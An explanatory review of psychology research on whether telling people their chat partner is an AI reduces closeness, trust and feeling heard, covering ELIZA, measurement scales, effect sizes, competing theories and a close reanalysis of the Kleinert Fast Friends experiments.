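# Does knowing that a chat partner is an AI change how much people bond with it?

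## What is being asked and how bonding is measured

Many people who chat with large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, come to like and trust them and feel understood by them. Psychologists group these feelings under social bonding, a growing sense of connection to a partner that includes closeness, liking, trust, and feeling understood and cared for. Researchers are increasingly studying how much these feelings depend on knowing that the partner is an AI.

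The simplest version of the question concerns a single message. Someone writes that a close friend has stopped returning her calls, and the reply reads: "That sounds painful, and confusing too. What do you miss most about her?" Researchers tell half the readers that a person wrote the reply and the other half that an AI did. Everyone reads the same words, so if the first half feels closer to the writer, the difference comes from what they were told. Real conversations are harder to compare because people and AIs write different replies.

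The word "disclosure" has two meanings in this research. AI disclosure means telling people that their chat partner is an AI. Self-disclosure means telling a partner personal things about oneself, which psychologists have long regarded as a main route to friendship. The full terms prevent confusion when researchers test whether AI disclosure reduces self-disclosure.

### ELIZA

The subject goes back to the mid-1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that held typed conversations in English. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained that the program scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock frame. It could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it would have treated any other words after "I am" the same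 way. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' remarks back on them as questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a patient who hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist knows nothing about boats. He argued that this assumption preserves the patient's "sense of being heard and understood".

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for months before she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reprints his 1967 and 1976 accounts of the episode. In the earlier one he remarked, "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine." IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* adds that other users still felt a sense of intimacy with the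 program after he explained how it worked.

This is thin evidence because it is one man's recollection, and a wish for privacy doesn't establish closeness, since typing about one's private life in front of the boss is awkward whether a person or a machine is replying. Nor does anyone know what the secretary would have typed to a human therapist. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum suggested the kind of experiment that could have helped, in which some people would be led to believe that a human at another typewriter was producing the replies and others would be told that they were communicating with a machine. He was interested in how credible the program was, not in how close people felt to it. But he had already noticed that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which means that what people are told about a partner can differ from what they believe about it.

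### Source, label and belief

Each message in these experiments has an actual source, which is the person or AI that wrote it. It also has a label, which is what the researchers tell participants about the writer and may be false. Its believed source is who or what participants think wrote it.

In ordinary life, people usually know whether they are talking to a person or an AI. Companion apps, for example, usually say in their descriptions that they are AIs. Comparing a friend with an app therefore can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing where they came from. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary the actual source of the messages and the label participants see independently, which takes four groups of participants. The averages below are invented closeness scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

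| | Label: a person | Label: an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A person's words** | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| **An AI's words** | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The label effect is the difference in bonding between partners described as human and as AI when the words are the same. Comparing along a row shows this effect, and here the AI label lowers bonding by 0.6 points. The source effect is the difference in bonding between a human's words and an AI's words when the label is the same. Comparing down a column shows this effect, and here the AI's words raise bonding by 0.6 points. In everyday life, people can compare only along the diagonal, between a human known to be human (4.0) and an AI known to be an AI (also 4.0).

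In this invented case, a researcher who ran only the two honestly labelled groups would find no gap and might conclude that people do not care whether they are talking to a person or an AI. They do care, but the AI's better wording makes up for the effect of its label. In general, the AI's advantage on the diagonal equals its advantage when both partners are labelled human, minus the amount by which the AI label lowers bonding with the AI's words. Here that is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If the label lowered bonding by different amounts for human and AI words, statisticians would call this an interaction, and a single figure for "the label effect" would mislead.

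Studies have found something close to this cancellation. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes two "dueling effects": readers rate AI-written language as more empathic than human language, but rate text as less empathic when they think it came from an AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the actual source from the presumed one and found both effects. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that recipients in that study felt equally heard by the AI and the human when the labels were accurate.

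The label effect matters for rules requiring AI disclosure, because those rules change what people are told about their partner. The source effect matters most when an AI takes part in a conversation without the people in it knowing. The diagonal comes nearest to the situation of someone choosing between a friend and a chatbot, but the match is loose. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign people a partner, whereas outside the laboratory people pick one.

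A label can affect only people who believe it. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used the two-by-two design for a scripted exchange between strangers and excluded six participants who doubted that the exchange was live. Excluding them was sensible, but it makes the result an estimate for people who believed the exchange was live.

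Participants may also doubt a label only in part. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, gave people AI-written replies, some of them labeled as human, and found that readers who suspected AI help behind the "human" replies rated those replies as less empathic. The researchers did not assign the suspicion, so readers may have found a reply hollow first and suspected AI afterwards. If suspicion does lower the ratings, then as more people use AI to write their messages, the gap between human-labeled and AI-labeled replies will shrink, even if people's opinion of AI does not improve.

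### The measures and what each one misses

Most studies of early bonding measure interpersonal closeness, meaning how near a person feels to a partner, and most of those use a single picture question. The Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale shows pairs of circles representing the respondent and the partner, ranging from separate to almost wholly overlapping, and the respondent picks the pair that fits. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, tested the scale on 772 people in the United States across three online studies. In one study, 120 people each thought of a particular person, and the average scores on the seven-step scale were 5.2 for their closest relationship, 3.7 for a friend and 2.3 for an acquaintance. Scores also had a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement) with an index the researchers built from several much longer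 questionnaires.

So the picture works and takes less than a minute, but it does not show why people feel close. Two people can choose the same circles, one because the partner was kind and the other because the partner also likes hiking. Gächter and colleagues' respondents were also rating people they already knew, so a 4 for a chat partner of fifteen minutes does not show that the partner feels slightly closer than a friend. The number of steps also differs between versions. Kleinert and colleagues used nine, and *Introducing IOS11 as an extended interactive version* (Baader, Starmer and colleagues, 2024) uses eleven.

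Feeling heard is a narrower idea. Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023), in *Feeling heard*, define it as the feeling that what one says is met with attention, empathy, respect and mutual understanding. Their scale has eight statements about a particular conversation, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). They began with five components (the four in the definition, plus having a chance to say what one wants to say), but answers on all five were so closely correlated that the scale gives one score. If an AI label lowers that score, the drop does not show whether people felt less empathy or less respect.

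The scale also has no item on whether the other person got something done for the respondent, although many people gave this as a reason when Roos and colleagues asked why they had felt heard. People may feel a kind of gratitude toward a chatbot that solves a problem for them, and the scale does not measure it.

Perceived responsiveness is the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about you. Roos and colleagues distinguish this general judgement about how a partner regards one's needs and goals from feeling heard, which arises from a specific exchange. A common questionnaire for perceived responsiveness has twelve items, including "My partner truly listens to me" and "My partner responds to my needs in a timely way" (*Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults*). These items suit couples, but a chatbot answers within seconds, so it could score well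 on timeliness with someone who feels no bond with it.

Items about listening and caring have a deeper problem. A respondent who is sure that software cannot care may mark "completely disagree" however comforting the conversation was. Part of the label effect on such a questionnaire would then reflect an opinion about machines rather than a difference in feeling. The IOS scale is less exposed to this problem because respondents place themselves in relation to the partner and don't have to judge the partner's mind.

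Researchers measure trust through ratings and behaviour. Ratings depend on which kind of trust people have in mind, since someone may rely on a chatbot for facts and still not confide in it. In a trust game, a player receives real money and decides how much to pass to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back. The amount passed serves as a measure of trust, though it may also reflect other motives. *The determinants of trust*, which used large representative samples in six countries, found that the returns players expected explained only a small part of what they sent, and it goes on to consider altruism and attitudes to risk. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment that found no systematic relation between risk attitudes and trust decisions.

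Altruism is the bigger problem when the partner is an AI. A player who sends money to a stranger partly to be generous has less reason to be generous to a program, so an AI label could reduce the transfer without changing trust. The game also leaves little room for differences to appear when many players send the maximum. Kleinert and colleagues dropped their planned analysis of the game because 47.4% of their participants did so.

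Some measures of bonding use what people do instead of their answers to questions. Kleinert and colleagues counted how many words participants wrote, reasoning that people who want to get on with a partner write more. They also measured self-disclosure with software that calculates the share of a text made up of three kinds of word (self-related pronouns, emotion words and words about social life). These counts avoid the problem of people's opinions about machines affecting their answers, since few people think about their word totals while chatting. But the counts are crude. "I love my friends" scores on every word, while "The scan found a tumour" scores almost nothing, though it tells the partner much more. A short reply to an AI may also only mean that the writer sees no need for the extra words that politeness requires between people.

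Loneliness questionnaires, such as the well-known UCLA Loneliness Scale, ask how often a person lacks companionship or feels left out. Because they cover a person's life in general rather than their bond with one partner, they are useful in trials lasting weeks but nearly useless after a 15-minute chat. Loneliness can also rise as bonding grows, for example if someone becomes fond of a chatbot and sees less of her friends.

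### Reading the size of an effect

Because the scales differ, many researchers report an effect size called d: the difference between two group averages, divided by the spread of individual scores. Suppose 200 people read the same reply, 100 under each label, and rate their closeness to the writer from 1 to 7. The average is 4.4 under the human label and 4.0 under the AI label, and the spread (the standard deviation) is 1.6. Then

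d = (4.4 − 4.0) / 1.6 = 0.25.

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random reader from the human-label group feels closer than a random reader from the AI-label group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The two groups' scores overlap almost entirely. Some papers instead report eta squared, the share of all the variation in scores that the label accounts for. With two groups of equal size, eta squared is d²/(d² + 4), so a d of 0.25 comes to about 1.5%.

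Because d is the gap divided by the spread, it depends partly on how much the readers differ from one another. If they had all been similar students with a spread of only 0.8, the same gap of 0.4 points would have given a d of 0.5, a medium effect instead of a small one, even though the label had shifted scores by the same amount.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a real difference of similar size. Readers rated medical advice as more empathic under a human label than under an AI label, with a d of 0.27. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.12 to 0.42, based on 700 ratings. The invented experiment with 200 readers would have had an interval from about −0.03 to 0.53. Because that interval includes zero, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

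Such a result does not show that the label makes no difference. To support that claim, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they fix in advance the smallest difference they would care about and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Kleinert and colleagues set that limit at 0.35 standard deviations when they compared how much closeness grew with human and AI partners, so a gap of 0.2 could still have existed.

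## Theories of why knowing might or might not matter

Whether an AI label weakens a bond depends on what creates the bond. If a question like "What do you miss most about her?" comforts people because it is the right thing to ask, they should feel much the same whoever wrote it. If it comforts them because somebody cared enough to ask, the label should matter a good deal. Psychologists have defended both views and several others, and each leads to a different prediction about the label's effect.

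### Social habits that ignore belief

In the 1990s, Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers socially without meaning to, a theory known as Computers Are Social Actors. According to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, they reasoned that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved in socially rich ways. On this account, people developed fast, automatic reactions to such behaviour, they still react this way when a machine displays it, and remembering that it is a machine takes effort.

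Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and were polite to them. They argued that anthropomorphism, a conscious belief that the computers had human qualities, could not explain the results. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that people responded socially even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. If Nass and Moon were right, labelling a chat partner as an AI should have little effect, because the label changes only what people believe.

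In the 1994 politeness experiment, a computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American culture, gave a test and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten participants rated the teaching on the same computer and ten on an identical one in the next room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People tend to be kinder about someone to their face than to a third party, and these participants did the same with the computer.

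Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, and the average was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty, since hardly anyone in the early 1990s had encountered a computer that displayed any social behaviour. Human brains have not evolved noticeably since then, so if the effect has gone, the evolutionary explanation was incomplete at best.

Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share data. Both new averages are close to the old polite score and well above the old frank one. But Dutch students in 2022 and Stanford students in 1994 may use rating scales differently, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

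*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots because they are still new and give much stronger social cues than a 1994 tutoring program. It also describes a revised version of the theory, in which people apply habits learned from dealing with media rather than with people. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-repeat of an earlier chatbot experiment. Conversational, humanlike wording still made the chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier experiment.

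Even if people keep their social habits with machines, those habits may be weaker. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, pointed out that researchers in this tradition usually took a known finding about people, replaced one person with a computer and showed a similar result. Such studies show that people respond socially to computers, but not whether they respond as much as they do to people. To compare the two, Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 students discuss, by text, which items from a plane crash would matter most for surviving in a desert. All the replies came from one set of scripts, but some students were told that their partner was a program and others that it was a student next door.

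Students who thought their partner was human wrote longer comments than students who thought it was a program (35 words on average, against 28). They also made about 12 remarks per conversation about the partner or the relationship, such as compliments or "What do you think?", against about 3 in the other group. This is a very large effect (d of roughly 1.2), but the difference may be smaller today. In 2003 people had little reason to expect a program to understand "Thanks, you've boosted my confidence a tad", whereas a large language model can answer it gracefully. The researchers counted remarks and did not ask students how close they felt to their partners.

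The evidence from a much larger set of studies is mixed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies in which people interacted with a human or with an artificial agent (a chatbot, virtual character or robot) that performed equally well. People found the agents less likeable and less socially present, but generally trusted them about as much as the humans. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the gap in likeability was no longer significant when the human and the agent looked alike. Ratings of rapport and empathy did not differ significantly either. The researchers searched the literature in February 2024, so most of these agents were much cruder than current chatbots.

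Zhou and colleagues also describe the threshold model of social influence, which could reconcile some of these results. In this model, automatic reactions to a realistic partner are the same whatever people believe, but deliberate social responses are stronger when they believe the partner is human. If so, Reeves and Nass could be right about automatic reactions but wrong about bonding, because people decide deliberately whether to confide in someone or which pair of circles to pick on the IOS scale.

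### Feeling understood

In the late 1980s the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described closeness as the result of a repeated exchange between two people. One of them reveals something personal and the other responds. If the first person sees the response as understanding, validating and caring, she feels closer and is likely to reveal more. Her interpretation of the response matters most, and it may differ from what the other person intended.

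In this model, a label can affect closeness only indirectly, such as by changing how people interpret a reply. Someone who believes a friend wrote "That sounds painful, and confusing too" may take it as a sign that the friend understood, but may see it as a stock phrase like ELIZA's if it is labeled as AI-written. If the reply picks up a detail that only an attentive reader would notice, they may feel understood under either label. The label could also change the first step of the loop. If people write less to an AI, as Shechtman and Horowitz's students did, they give their partner less to respond to.

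Research on written replies gives this model some support. In Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht's *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, readers found the AI's replies more responsive even when told who had written each one, and this partly explained why they rated the AI's replies as more compassionate. However, these readers were judging replies to other people's troubles. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg's *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) likewise found that the wording of relationship advice affected empathy ratings more than the label did.

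Researchers could test the model by comparing people who felt equally understood, some told their partner was an AI and others told it was human. If those told it was an AI still felt less close, something other than responsiveness affects closeness. Opinions about machines can lower the caring scores on responsiveness questionnaires, so researchers would need to measure feeling understood separately from feeling cared for.

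Responsiveness may also explain only the early part of a relationship. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) draws on research on close relationships and accepts that chatbots can be responsive in ways people find supportive. But it argues that chatbots make only superficial requests of their users, so users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one, a loss that a fifteen-minute experiment could not detect.

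### Whether anyone is there to care

Many people object to simulated empathy even when it is well worded. *The illusion of empathy* describes authenticity as a match between what a person feels or thinks and what they express. A friend's "I'm so sorry" is authentic if the friend is sorry, but a language model's is not if the model feels no sorrow. Judgements of authenticity therefore depend on mind perception, which is attributing thoughts, feelings or agency to something.

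Psychologists often divide empathy into understanding a feeling, sharing it and wanting to help. A program can plausibly do something like the first, such as identifying that a message expresses grief, but it is much harder to believe that it shares the grief. An AI label should therefore weaken replies such as "My heart aches for you" the most and have little effect on replies such as "You sound torn between calling her and giving her space". *The Artificial-Empathy Paradox* (Perry, 2026), which summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, reports that the label's effect came mainly from replies emphasising emotional sharing and care.

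People differ a lot in how much it bothers them that a chat partner is an AI. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for dealing with stress, two participants who knew they were using a chatbot reacted differently. One wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while the other felt that it "was trying to be understanding". A moderate average effect of labelling a chat partner as AI could therefore come from some people who mind very much and others who don't mind at all.

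There is also a philosophical dispute about whether simulated empathy is worth having, which is separate from the psychological question of whether people discount it. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, and think they could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend solely on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't recognise it as genuine. This is a fair objection to dismissing AI empathy merely because recipients do. By the same reasoning, a user's feeling that a chatbot cares would not establish that its empathy is valuable. The article adds that attitudes can change, as attitudes to animals have, in which case the label effect could shrink over time.

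### Changing how human an AI seems

If bonding depends on perceiving a mind, encouraging people to see more of a mind in an AI should change how they treat it. Two experiments come close to testing this. Participants in both knew they were dealing with AI but differed in how they pictured it.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a video of under five minutes, or no video. The videos had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator, but presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for emotional capacities (2.15, against 1.62 in the other groups) and for cognitive ones such as reasoning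 (5.00 against 4.47). The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change these ratings.

A few minutes of video shifted people's ideas about AI minds, but even the companion group's emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. People who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in AI, yet they trusted what language models produce less (4.31) than people who watched the tool video (4.77). Trust in information is different from willingness to confide.

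Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and found the same effect on how much of a mind people attributed to AI. They also had participants answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had seen, although those who saw the machine video were less inclined to follow answers that contradicted themselves. Neither experiment measured closeness, but the results suggest that reminding people an AI is a machine changes little if they already think so.

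Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, varied the chatbot itself rather than what people were told about it. They first surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries after a chat of about four minutes on everyday topics. When asked directly, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. But when people described in their own words what made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% mentioned whether it understood their perspective, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. This fits the responsiveness model better than the idea that people start by looking for a mind, though people may not know what influences them.

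The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They independently varied the chatbot's style and its sociability. The version with a humanlike style had a name, used emojis and informal language, and varied its speed. The version with humanlike sociability was warm and asked follow-up questions. Compared with the plainest chatbot, the version that was humanlike in both respects scored 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike, and people sent it more messages (d = 0.25).

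In a trust game with real incentives, however, participants entrusted almost the same amount to both versions (d = 0.002), and an equivalence test ruled out differences as large as 0.2. The researchers suggest that people saw the humanlike chatbot as no more competent or aligned with their goals, so they had no new reason to trust it. The conversation topics, such as food preferences, also gave people little reason to think about trust.

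These averages combine countries where people responded differently. Humanlike design made Brazilians more likely to say they trusted AI, would use it again and saw it as a friend. Japanese participants were less likely to say each of these things when the chatbot had a humanlike style without the warmth. These comparisons are exploratory, with about 100 people for each version in each country. The increase in perceived human-likeness was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, so the Japanese reaction can't simply be due to seeing the chatbot as more human.

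The experiment is weaker evidence against mind perception than it may seem, because the humanlike design did not significantly raise ratings of how conscious the chatbot was. People can find a chatbot's manner more human without believing that it is conscious.

### Empathy as a signal of future help

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, offers another reason why people discount AI empathy. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry proposes that genuine human empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person is, and that empathy loses much of this function when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the function of human empathy similarly in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking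 Empathy in the Age of AI*: "in the future, if I need help, I can turn to you."

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is a 50% chance that a new friend would help you in a crisis. Helpful friends send a long, thoughtful message 80% of the time when you are upset, and unhelpful ones do so 20% of the time. If you get such a message, the chance that this friend would help rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Now suppose that AI makes these messages easy to write, so that helpful friends send them 90% of the time and unhelpful ones 60%. The same message then raises the chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A kind message from a chatbot that writes kindly to everyone gives you no such information.

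Perry's argument therefore applies to messages from people too. If you find out that a friend used AI to write a condolence note, you can infer less about the friend from it, even if the friend is sincerely sad. Someone concerned only with authenticity might forgive the friend, because the feeling was real.

*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) describes experiments that varied how much effort storytellers and responders put in. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported. Varying effort tests its influence better than just asking about it, though people may also infer effort from a reply that has already moved them.

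One difficulty is that participants in most of these experiments will never meet their partner again. If empathy matters as a sign of future help, a stranger's empathy should matter little in a one-off study, and an AI label should do little to reduce its value. Perry could answer that people read these signals out of habit, even when there is no future to predict. That is plausible, but Reeves and Nass gave the same kind of explanation for politeness to computers. A stronger test would use friends or partners. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* lists this as an open question, along with how human empathy compares with that of an AI the person already has a relationship with.

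### Less to fear from a machine

An AI label might also help people bond with a chat partner. People hide things from each other because they fear embarrassment, gossip or a change in how others see them, and a program seems less risky to confide in. In a 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people who believed a computer was running an on-screen interviewer were less afraid of self-disclosure than those who believed a person was operating it. *The compassion illusion* notes that users often describe emotional-support chatbots as "safe" and "non-judgmental", and some people choose AI over a person for this reason.

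In Zhou and colleagues' preprint, self-disclosure to agents and humans did not differ significantly and the statistical analysis favoured no difference, which gives little support for a general effect. But the theory concerns things people are ashamed of. Few people would be ashamed to say they are vegetarian, which was one of the personal remarks in Shechtman and Horowitz's desert conversations. An average over many ordinary topics could miss an increase in confessions about debt or drinking.

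Self-disclosure may also build less closeness when people know their partner is an AI. When a friend hears something shameful and stays kind, the kindness matters because the friend could have turned away. If people confide in an AI because its opinion of them doesn't matter, its acceptance may not matter much either. An AI label could therefore increase self-disclosure and reduce closeness in the same conversation, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

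### Rival predictions

More than one of these theories can be true, which makes them hard to separate. An AI label might also lower ratings because people dislike AI, and Kleinert and colleagues criticize existing theories of human-AI interaction for neglecting such attitudes. A general dislike should lower ratings of practical advice as much as ratings of sympathy, whereas ratings of sympathy should fall more if mind perception or Perry's argument is right. The table gives the result that would count most directly against each theory.

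| Theory | Expected effect of an AI label | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Little or none | A clear drop in bonding when the words are the same |
| Responsiveness | Less bonding only if people feel less understood | A drop among people who felt equally understood |
| Mind perception and authenticity | Less bonding, mainly when replies express shared feeling or care | An equal drop for replies that only show understanding |
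| Empathy as a signal | Less bonding, mainly where future help matters; AI-assisted human messages also suffer | An equal drop whether or not the partners could meet again |
| Less fear of judgement | More self-disclosure on embarrassing topics; closeness may not follow | No increase in self-disclosure on those topics |

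## The Fast Friends experiments on closeness

Yin, Jia and Wakslak studied feeling heard by varying both who wrote the words and whether they were labelled as human or AI. Kleinert and colleagues did the same for closeness, with 492 students at German universities between March and June 2024. According to the title of their paper, AI outperforms humans at establishing closeness, "but only when labelled as human", though the published figures support a more modest conclusion.

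In Study 1, Kleinert and colleagues told all the participants that their partner was human, but varied whether a person or an AI wrote the partner's words and whether the topics were light or personal. Study 2 used only the personal topics and added two groups who were told that their partner was an AI. Its other two groups were the Study 1 participants who had discussed personal topics, so anything unusual about those groups affects both studies.

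### A recipe for closeness between strangers

Both studies used a shortened version of the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists developed in the 1990s to make strangers feel close within an hour. *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (Aron, Melinat and colleagues, 1997) describes the full version, in which two people take turns reading out 36 questions and tasks over 45 minutes, and both respond to each. The early questions are easy, such as whom they would invite to dinner. Later ones ask about their most terrible memory, for example, or what they like about their partner. In a psychology class, pairs who did this scored 4.06 on a seven-point measure of closeness, compared with 3.25 for pairs assigned small talk (d = 0.88).

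Aron and colleagues wanted to produce a temporary feeling of closeness, and they doubted that 45 minutes could create loyalty or commitment. But seven weeks after one of their studies, 57% of the 58 pairs they could follow up had talked again. The follow-up had no comparison group, and classmates often talk anyway.

They also tested something like a label by telling some pairs that they had been carefully matched with a person who would like them, and telling others that there was no special reason to expect this. What the pairs were told made no detectable difference to closeness. But with 71 pairs, the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so it could have missed an effect as small as that of the AI label in Kleinert and colleagues' study.

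The procedure also works by text. In *Not such fast friends?*, Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025) had 286 pairs of strangers talk for 36 minutes, either face to face or by text message. Among those texting, pairs who used the Fast Friends questions felt closer than pairs who made small talk (2.89 against 2.48 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.36).

### One session

Kleinert and colleagues prepared the partners' replies before the experiment began. Ten women and ten men answered the questions in a laboratory, and the researchers picked three women and three men at random. They generated the AI replies with PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 19 February 2024. In a one-sentence prompt, they asked it for biographies of six typical students aged 25 and for answers from those students' perspectives.

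Suppose that Jana, an invented participant, is in a group told that their partner is human. She signs a consent form stating that she will interact with another person, then waits 50 seconds while the screen shows a message that another woman is being located. She types her name and age and then sees her partner's answer: "I am Anna, 25 years old, and I study law". They also exchange answers about where they live and what they study. The AI wrote these three introductory answers for every partner, even when a human wrote the later ones.

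Jana now rates her closeness to Anna on the nine-step IOS scale, which gives a baseline. She then answers eight questions. In the "deep talk" version, these include what she values most in a friendship, her most valuable memory and when she last cried. In the "small talk" version, she would be asked about things like her favourite season. After typing each answer, she sometimes waits 3 to 10 seconds, as if Anna were still writing, and then Anna's answer stays on the screen for at least 25 seconds. After the eighth question, Jana rates her closeness again. She then plays a trust game and fills in some questionnaires. The whole session takes about 40 minutes. Two weeks after the last participant has finished, she gets an email telling her that the exchange wasn't live and who really wrote the replies.

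Anna never reacts to anything Jana writes. Kleinert and colleagues left out the tasks that need a reaction, and the human writers answered without seeing a partner's answers. The exchange is more like two people filling in the same questionnaire and swapping copies. ELIZA, by contrast, reused what people had typed. The experiment therefore leaves out the partner's response, which is central to Reis and Shaver's model of closeness. Heidelberg University's press release about the research, *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026), gives a different impression: "Either a person or a chatbot responded to the answers."

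### Study 1: the AI's lead in deep talk

Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would feel closer to human partners, especially in deep talk, because people widely regard emotion as a human speciality. Instead, after deep talk, people who had read the AI's replies felt closer to their partner (mean 4.48) than people who had read human replies (mean 3.85, p = 0.028). The difference (d of about 0.36) is as large as the advantage of intimate questions over small talk among Leckfor and colleagues' texting pairs.

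In small talk, the human replies scored higher than the AI's (4.33 against 3.82), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.091). The replies, which Kleinert and colleagues published in English translation, make a human advantage seem plausible. When asked to invent an ice cream flavour, the AI, writing as Thomas, chose vanilla, "without any frills". One of the human writers wondered about pizza flavour, since spaghetti ice cream already exists.

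However, these are closeness scores at the end of the session, and the groups started with different scores. Kleinert and colleagues also reported how much closeness rose in each group, so subtracting the rise from the final score gives the starting score. In deep talk, the group that read the AI's replies started at 4.48 − 1.33 = 3.15 and the group that read human replies started at 3.85 − 1.07 = 2.78, a difference of 0.37 points. Both groups had read the same three introductory answers under the same label before this baseline measure, so the AI's later replies can't have caused the difference, which must be due to chance.

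That leaves 0.26 of the AI's 0.63-point lead that could be due to the deep talk itself. Based on the margins of error in the paper, the 95% interval for this remainder is about −0.1 to 0.6, so it may be zero. In small talk, the human replies happened to start ahead by the same amount (3.20 against 2.83), which accounts for most of their lead at the end.

These figures come from subtracting rounded averages. Kleinert and colleagues have made their raw data public, so anyone can run a proper analysis that adjusts for the baseline scores. They committed in advance to analysing only the final scores, arguing that the baseline already reflects what people have learned about the partner, including the label, and that subtracting it would remove part of what they wanted to study. This is a good reason when comparing labels, but it doesn't apply when comparing human and AI writers, because participants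 gave their baseline ratings before reading anything that differed between the two.

With human replies, closeness rose about as much in deep talk (1.07 points) as in small talk (1.13 points). By contrast, Aron and colleagues and Leckfor and colleagues both found a clear advantage for intimate questions among live human pairs. Kleinert and colleagues' version was shorter and also lacked a partner who responds, and much of the advantage may come from those responses. If so, the AI did well against human replies that lacked one of the main strengths of live conversation.

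Another of the paper's findings has stronger support. When people believe that their partner is human, an AI's prepared answers increase closeness about as much as a person's do. Across both kinds of talk, closeness rose by 1.16 points with the AI's replies and 1.10 with the human ones, and the equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 0.35 standard deviations.

### Study 2: the effect of the label

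In Study 2, everyone had deep talk. Closeness at the end averaged 3.72 among people who were told that their partner was an AI and 4.17 among those told that their partner was human (p = 0.028). The 0.45-point difference is a small effect (d of about 0.24), and its 95% interval, 0.03 to 0.46, ranges from tiny to nearly medium. According to the press release, closeness "clearly dipped".

People still bonded with partners labeled as AI. Closeness rose by 1.03 points in that group, about 85% of the 1.21-point rise among people whose partners were labeled as human.

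The paper's text gives the final average for each label and for each kind of writer, but not for the two AI-labelled groups separately, so these have to be estimated. The 164 people who read human replies averaged 3.77, and the 80 of them who had the human label averaged 3.85, so the other 84, who had the AI label, averaged about 3.69 ((164 × 3.77 − 80 × 3.85) / 84). The same method gives about 3.74 for the people who read the AI's replies and knew that an AI had written them. The reported group sizes are inconsistent by three people, but this changes the estimates by only about 0.01.

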